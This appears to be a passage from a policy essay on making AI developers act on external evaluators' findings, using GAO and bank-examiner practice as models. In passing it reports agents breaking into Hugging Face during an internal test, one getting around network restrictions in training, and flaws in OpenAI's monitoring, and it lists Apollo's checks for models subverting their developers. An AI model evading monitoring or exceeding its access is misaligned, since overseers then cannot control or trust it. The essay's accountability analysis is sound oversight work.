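The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can't order a federal agency to do anything, but by the end of fiscal 2024, agencies had carried out 70 per cent of the recommendations it made in fiscal 2020. The previous year's rate was 75 per cent. GAO waits four years before calculating the rate because agencies often need that long and seldom carry out a recommendation that is still open by then.

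GAO staff decide whether an agency has done enough to implement a recommendation, so the implementation rate doesn't rely only on the agency's own claims. But like an evaluator's acceptance rate, it counts large and small changes alike, and auditors can raise it by leaving out unwelcome recommendations.

The US Government Accountability Office can't punish agencies that ignore its recommendations, but it keeps following up on them. The head of an agency must send congressional committees a written statement about each recommendation within 180 days. The office lists open recommendations on a public website and writes to agency heads about the most important ones. An AI evaluator and a developer could copy most of this by contract, but they would have no equivalent of Congress, which sets the agencies' budgets and can call their heads to testify about recommendations they haven't carried out.

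Four years is also much too long for an AI developer. If agencies worked through 70 per cent of recommendations in four years at a steady pace, they would finish only about 6 per cent in the first four months, which is how long Apollo will spend at OpenAI. Some problems, such as the funding of NASA's safety offices, take far longer to fix.

### What AI developers have promised

No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly promised to answer every finding from evaluators in writing by a set date. None appears to publish a list of open findings or to have a public rule that an overdue finding delays a release. Private contracts may contain such terms, but outsiders can't rely on them.

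The public commitments, such as Anthropic's three tiers, deal mainly with what evaluators may see and publish. So do METR's October proposals, which CNA summarised as private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots, but the company could learn of a blind spot this way and still not act on it.

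Apollo's assignment shows the gap more clearly. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo will assess:

- training did not give them a reason to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not provoke them to try;
- they have not tried while OpenAI was using them internally;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports on its work, including the questions it couldn't assess. But the announced terms don't specify what OpenAI would do if Apollo found one of the claims false. If the fourth claim were false, for instance, OpenAI could improve its monitoring before training another model, or it could carry on and promise to investigate.

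Some existing practices resemble parts of the bank procedure. METR's summary of its recommendations on gpt-oss lists what OpenAI did about each one, much as a public register would. METR (2026) reviewed a planned revision of Anthropic's February risk report and promised a further review if the published version contained changes that affected its opinions. That promise gives Anthropic a reason to make the revisions it has announced, but the review would only check the document's wording, not whether a safeguard works.

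Independent checks on repairs are rarer. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every monitoring flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A bank would have kept those findings open until the fixes were verified.

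Warnings from in-house staff should be recorded in the same way. Two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the company had entered their warning in a register as a self-identified finding, the executives would have had to either assign an owner and a deadline or explain in writing why they refused. Embedded evaluators could have read the entry later without either employee having to risk talking to them.

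### The proposed assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on information from the company and widen their assessment from mostly a particular system to the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

They regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, which involves more access to private information. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

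A higher level of assurance could help when a manager decides whether to accept a finding, because the evidence would be harder to dispute. But even if a second-level audit left little doubt that a developer's monitoring was poor, the developer could leave it that way. Customers might also mistake the assurance level for a safety grade, when it describes how thoroughly auditors have looked.

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and major releases or serious incidents to trigger new reviews. Letting a favourable conclusion lapse makes sense, since a model that was safe in March may have changed by June. But if unfavourable conclusions also lapsed, a developer could close a finding by replacing the model, even if the successor had the same flaw. An unfavourable finding should stay open until someone has tested the successor.

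Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements. If a public buyer asked to see a developer's overdue findings before signing a contract, the developer would have a commercial reason to deal with them. They also propose a supervisory body that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. This would make findings more reliable, but it wouldn't penalise a developer for ignoring them.

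### Making an overdue finding delay a release

A developer could adopt its own rule against releasing a model while an immediate finding about it is overdue. A named executive could grant an exception, but only in writing, with reasons and an expiry date. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a release, but only if it hears about the problem and decides to act. The rule would delay the release automatically, and anyone who wanted to go ahead would have to justify it.

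Under such a rule, if a delay costs $5 million a week and a correction takes three weeks, grading a finding immediate instead of ordinary would cost the developer $15 million. Its managers would therefore have good reason to dispute every grade. The evaluator could set the grade and the board committee could hear appeals, with a record of how often each side won. That record would show if an evaluator called everything immediate or the committee always sided with management.

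The rule would also have to cover more than releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and the one that got around its network restrictions in September was still in training. For findings about monitoring or containment, the deadline would have to apply to the next training run or to internal use of agents.

Company lawyers may object to keeping such a register. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A list of overdue findings would be useful evidence in such a case, and courts don't give AI evaluators' reports the special protection they give bank examiners' opinions. But a developer that had corrected its problems on time could use the same list to show a court when it learned of each one, what it did and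 who checked the result.
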